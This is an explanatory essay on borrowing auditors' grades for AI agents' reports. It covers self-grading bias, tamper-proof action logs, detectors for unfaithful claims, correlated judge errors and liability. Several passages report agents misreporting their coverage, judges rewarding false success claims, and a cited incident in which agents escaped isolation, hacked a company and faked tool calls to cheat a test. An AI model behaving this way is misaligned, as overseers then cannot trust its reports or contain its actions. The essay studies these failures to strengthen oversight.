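| All except what was missing | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| All except who could supply it | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the safe alternative | 91.4% | 0.0% |

The stop label is the field most like a grade, and leaving it out did the most harm. In a related test, adding only the label reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 percent to zero, while adding only the reason, a statement of what was missing, reduced them to 73.4 percent.

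This is the closest test of a machine-readable grade, but its design made the label more likely to work. The researchers had told the last model to stop for an explicit obstacle but not for a mere caveat. The tasks also had clear rules, whereas an agent that receives a qualified report often has to judge whether it can continue.

A machine-readable grade would store the parts of a graded report, including the values affected, in fields that software copies unchanged, alongside the agents' prose. A program could then refuse to sign a purchase based on a disclaimed report, or stop a later agent from upgrading a grade without new evidence.

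The values matter because gaps that are immaterial individually can be material in total. Suppose three subagents each review some of a company's contracts, with a materiality threshold of $1 million for the whole task. They leave contracts worth $0.6 million, $0.3 million and $0.5 million unread, and each gives a clean grade because its own gap is below the threshold. The lead agent should qualify its report, because the unread contracts total $1.4 million. It can do that only if it receives the amounts as well as the grades.

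Structured fields would pass along a false clean grade as reliably as a true one, and Shi and colleagues warn that a neatly filled field looks as if someone has validated it. They also argue that a single score cannot convey why an agent was unsure. They propose passing along part of the model's internal state, which preserved its uncertainty better than a score or a written statement did in a small test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But people cannot read that internal state, and using it requires access to the model's internals, so a grade with reasons would be more practical for most users.

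### The trial that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a trial of audit-style grades on AI output. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for user studies on which ways of showing an agent's uncertainty lead people to rely on the agent appropriately.

A useful trial would recruit people who already commission this kind of work, such as managers who buy contract reviews. They would receive several reports a day for at least a month and decide whether to accept each one, check part of it or send it back. The researchers would know which reports were flawed, and would keep serious flaws about as rare as they are in practice. They would randomly assign people to see the same findings with free-text caveats, a percentage, a grade alone, a grade with reasons, or no stated doubt.

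The main measure would be the percentage of flawed reports that people checked minus the percentage of sound reports they checked. The manager who caught eight errors by checking 20 reports would score 67 points, because she checked 80 percent of the flawed reports (8 of 10) and 13 percent of the sound ones (12 of 90). The manager who checked 40 at random would score about zero. The researchers would also record how many errors reached the final decision and how much time people spent, since identifying a doubtful report helps little if the person cannot resolve the doubt.

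To measure habituation, researchers could have the agent qualify a tenth of its reports for some people and half for others, then compare how each group responds in the first week and the last. They could also send the same reports through a chain of agents, with each report's grade in either prose or protected fields, and count how many qualifications still change what the last agent does.

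## Who should set the grade: the agent, a second model or a person?

An auditor gives an opinion on accounts that someone else prepared. Auditors need a licence, a regulator inspects their work, and investors can sue them for a careless opinion. An agent that grades its own report is like a finance director who signs the audit opinion on the company's accounts. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust AI companies that are "checking their own homework", and users have the same reason to distrust an agent. This is the most serious objection to borrowing the auditors' categories, because trust in an audit opinion depends partly on who signed it.

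A defender of self-grading can point out that an agent already knows things an auditor has to look for. If nine contracts would not open, the error messages are in its transcript, and it can disclose in a sentence what an outsider might need hours to find. The experiments with confessions suggest that models can often do this when asked. But such a disclosure resembles the information that management must give the auditor. Honest managers make an audit much easier, but the auditor still writes the opinion.

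Models also tend to overrate their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write software fixes and rate how likely each was to be correct. When it rated the fixes in a fresh conversation, it scored a working fix above a broken one 99 percent of the time. That fell to 92 percent when it rated the fix in a follow-up message, and to 89 percent when it wrote and rated the fix in the same response. In another setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when it judged the code in the conversation where it had written it.

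Khullar and colleagues found that the bias came from having the work earlier in the same conversation, which is where an agent normally writes its final report. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. A developer can avoid much of the bias by sending the transcript and report to a new copy of the same model. The study tested short tasks, so the size of the bias after hundreds of steps is unknown.

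### Which parts of a grade a program can check

A grade combines several judgements, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Part of the grade | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The agent opened 31 of 40 contracts | A program compares the transcript with the list of files |
| Materiality | The other nine could change the buyer's offer | A program applies the user's threshold if it knows what each file is worth, and otherwise someone has to judge |
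| Conclusion | None of the 31 contains a change-of-control clause | Someone reads the contracts again |

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* needed a model only to interpret the agents' prose claims about coverage. If agents used a standard field to list the files they had read, a program could do that part too.

Checking coverage can rule out a clean grade but can't establish that one is justified. Agents reported a planted defect 1.8 percent of the time when the evidence for it had not fully appeared in their tool results, and 83.2 percent of the time when it had. Even with all the evidence, they missed about one in six defects.

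Materiality depends on what the user wants. A buyer who mainly wants the company's patents may not care about $3 million of customer contracts. The user can settle much of this by setting a threshold in advance, but a threshold doesn't help if the only record of a contract's value is inside the file that won't open.

Checking the conclusion can take as long as the original task, especially when the agent reports that it found nothing.

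### Records that the agent cannot rewrite

Checking against the transcript works only if the transcript is accurate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an incident in which agents broke out of isolation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

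One remedy is to have something other than the agent keep the record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for what it observed, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it to a public log. The owner can then reconstruct what happened without trusting the agent or the company running it, but only for services that take part.

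*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) applies the idea to training. A separate program signs each command an agent runs, and the agent can't reach that program or its key. In one task, the agent writes a small piece of software and reports the result of its last test run. One of the 17 tests has reference data that contradict the task's rules, so every correct solution fails it and an honest agent has to report a failure. The scoring program compares the report with the signed result and gives no reward to an agent that reports tests it never ran, even if its software works.

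Ghosh also tests the scoring programs before using them. They must give full marks to honest solutions and no marks to any of 40 scripted cheats, which include faked test runs. In another task, agents replacing a leaked access key broke the rules in 11 of 24 attempts by opening a different service's secrets file. The signed record showed this, but a grader who saw only the finished work would have missed it.

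Under the definition in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), the designer still has to choose which actions to record, such as file writes or messages to other agents. The log must tie each action to the agent that did it, its inputs and outputs, and its place in the sequence. Neither the agent nor its operator can then change an entry without detection. Such a log can prove that an agent opened a contract, but it can't prove that the agent understood the clause on page 12.

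### How well a second model checks a report

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to find false or unsupported claims in coding agents' reports. More than a third of the reports in their sample contained at least one. FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, picks out each checkable claim, compares it with the record of the work and returns a verdict with the evidence. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error the researchers had found, such as a real test result for the wrong version of a program.

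They compared it with simply asking the same model, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both methods used the same reports and records. The published percentages for the comparison are based on 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
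| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because a detector that approved every claim would be right 79 percent of the time. The *F1 score* combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector had a precision of 90.93 percent, a recall of 86.98 percent and an F1 of 88.91 percent on unfaithful claims. Its F1 on faithful claims was 97.21 percent. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer unfaithful claims count as much as the faithful ones.

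FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. It was also sometimes too strict. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file, as that command normally does, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector, and recommend using the detector to support human review rather than replace it.

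A detector that checks claims is also of little use for finding omissions. An agent that doesn't mention that it left nine contracts unread may make no false claim, so a grade also needs a coverage check.

### When review makes the work worse

In FinancialAuditBench, Huang and colleagues asked ten models to review and correct the same 45 audit workpapers, each completed by a randomly chosen model. Only 13 of the 45 passed every check before review. After review by Claude Opus 5.5, 28 did, and the average score on individual checks rose from 87.34 to 94.57 percent. All ten reviewers raised the average score, but the three weakest got only 15 workpapers to pass. Some workpapers scored lower after review.

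GPT-6 Astra was one of those three, although it had done better when it started from blank workpapers. Perhaps models accept too much of what is already written. This is weak evidence, because each reviewer had only one attempt per workpaper. A reviewer that only sets a grade at least can't damage the work.

Reviewers do badly when they can't see the evidence, and can mistake a needless disclaimer for caution. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that had three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It answered that the passages did not settle the question. A judge model that was given only the answer approved it all three times. When the judge was also given the passages, it identified a price range in one of them.

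Letting the judge see the source improved results more than using a better judge, across three judge models whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. Kumar and colleagues also had a system revise its answers using a judge's feedback. When the judge had not seen the instructions, the share of instructions the answers followed fell from 84 to 70 percent. Simply telling the system to revise its answers raised the share to 87 percent.

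Confident wording can also mislead a reviewer. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five models to spot customer-service agents that claimed success after failing. The best judge ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one only 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The judges tended to score agents that admitted failure as worse than agents that failed and claimed success, so grades from such judges would reward false claims of success.

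None of these judges was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. FaithDetector's better results may be due to its newer model and its claim-by-claim method, though the two studies measured different things. Advani also trained a simple program on the words in the transcripts. When each method flagged a tenth of the cases, the program caught 72 percent of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13 percent. However, half of the program's flags were false alarms.

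### Reviewers that share the agent's blind spots

A second opinion adds little if both models make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56.

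Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges, that gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

If an agent and its reviewer shared errors to the same degree, the reviewer would miss most of the agent's errors. Suppose each is wrong about 8 reports in 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about fewer than 1 report in 100, and the reviewer would catch more than 7 of the agent's 8 errors. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong about nearly 5, and the reviewer would catch only about 3.

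Choosing a reviewer from another company may not help much. In the same study, frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. The older *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges were especially generous to models from their own provider and underrated models more accurate than themselves. A cheap, less accurate reviewer might therefore grade a better agent's sound work too low.

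### Comparing the arrangements

A user could accept the agent's own grade, let a program lower that grade when the record contradicts it, or have a separate reviewer set the grade.

| | Self-grading | Self-grading with a record check | Separate reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | Almost none | Small, once someone has built the check | Perhaps a few dollars for a model, hours of work for a person |
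| Delay | None | Seconds | Minutes for a model, hours or days for a person |
| What it catches | Gaps the agent notices and admits | Also gaps that leave a trace in the record | Also some errors of judgement |
| Main weakness | False clean grades | Clean grades for thorough-looking but poor work | Shared blind spots, missing evidence and confident wording |

In the file reviews described earlier, the record check would have exposed the gap in all 622 reports that misled the user about coverage. But agents that touched every file still missed about a third of the planted defects, and the check would not have changed their clean grades.

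The program should be able to lower a grade but not raise it, because it can find reasons for doubt but can't establish that the work is sound. If the record shows that an agent opened every file but still qualified its report, the agent may have had another reason, such as a blurred page. The program should also never replace an adverse grade with a disclaimer. These rules don't correct agents that qualify too often, so a person should be able to raise a grade, giving a reason.

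Whether to add a reviewer depends on what a mistake would cost. Claude Opus 5.5 took about 11 minutes and $3.30 on average to complete a workpaper in FinancialAuditBench, while auditors estimated that the same kinds of work would take 2 to 12 hours. Having a model review a workpaper might cost about as much as having it complete one. Suppose 5 percent of clean grades are wrong and a reviewer catches half of them. If each wrong grade costs the user $10,000, a review saves $250 on average, far more than the $3.30 it costs. If each wrong grade costs $50, a review saves only $1.25 and isn't worth adding. A lawyer's review would make sense only when the stakes are much larger.

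Money may sometimes do more good when spent on the work itself than on grading it. When Huang and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum, the share of workpapers that passed every check rose from 43.61 to 71.11 percent, and the cost rose from $2.96 to $8.27. The extra effort improves the work but doesn't provide an independent opinion on it.

A separate reviewer also needs protection from people who want a clean grade. An agent's operator could run the reviewer repeatedly and keep the best result, which is an easy form of opinion shopping. If a reviewer wrongly approves a flawed report 20 percent of the time, and the runs are independent, five runs will produce at least one clean grade 67 percent of the time. Keeping every grade in a record that the operator can't edit would expose the repeated runs.

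Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of AI companies disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A $3 review wouldn't justify a regulator on that scale, but a company that sells grading to thousands of customers might.

### Who answers for a wrong clean grade

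An agent can't pay damages or lose a licence, so a person or company has to answer for its grades. The law has not yet settled which person or company that is. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described the question as wide open in June. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) still found essential gaps in December, especially over the developers of the underlying models.

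Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's business. Agents' reports differ from search summaries, and other courts may disagree, but a company that sells graded reports would be unwise to rely on a notice that AI can make mistakes.

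Lindley's 1895 standard for auditors, reasonable care without a guarantee, would suit this situation. If a contract-review service gives a clean grade although its own log shows nine unopened files of material value, it should pay for the resulting loss, because a simple check would have caught the error. The service has a better defence if the agent read an ambiguous clause as a competent lawyer might have. If the buyer set the materiality threshold at $5 million and then lost a $3 million customer, the buyer chose that risk.

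Naming a human reviewer makes it clearer whom to blame, but it protects users only if that person has time to check the work. Someone who approves 200 reports in an eight-hour day spends, on average, less than two and a half minutes on each. A contract for graded reports should therefore state what the reviewer examines before signing.
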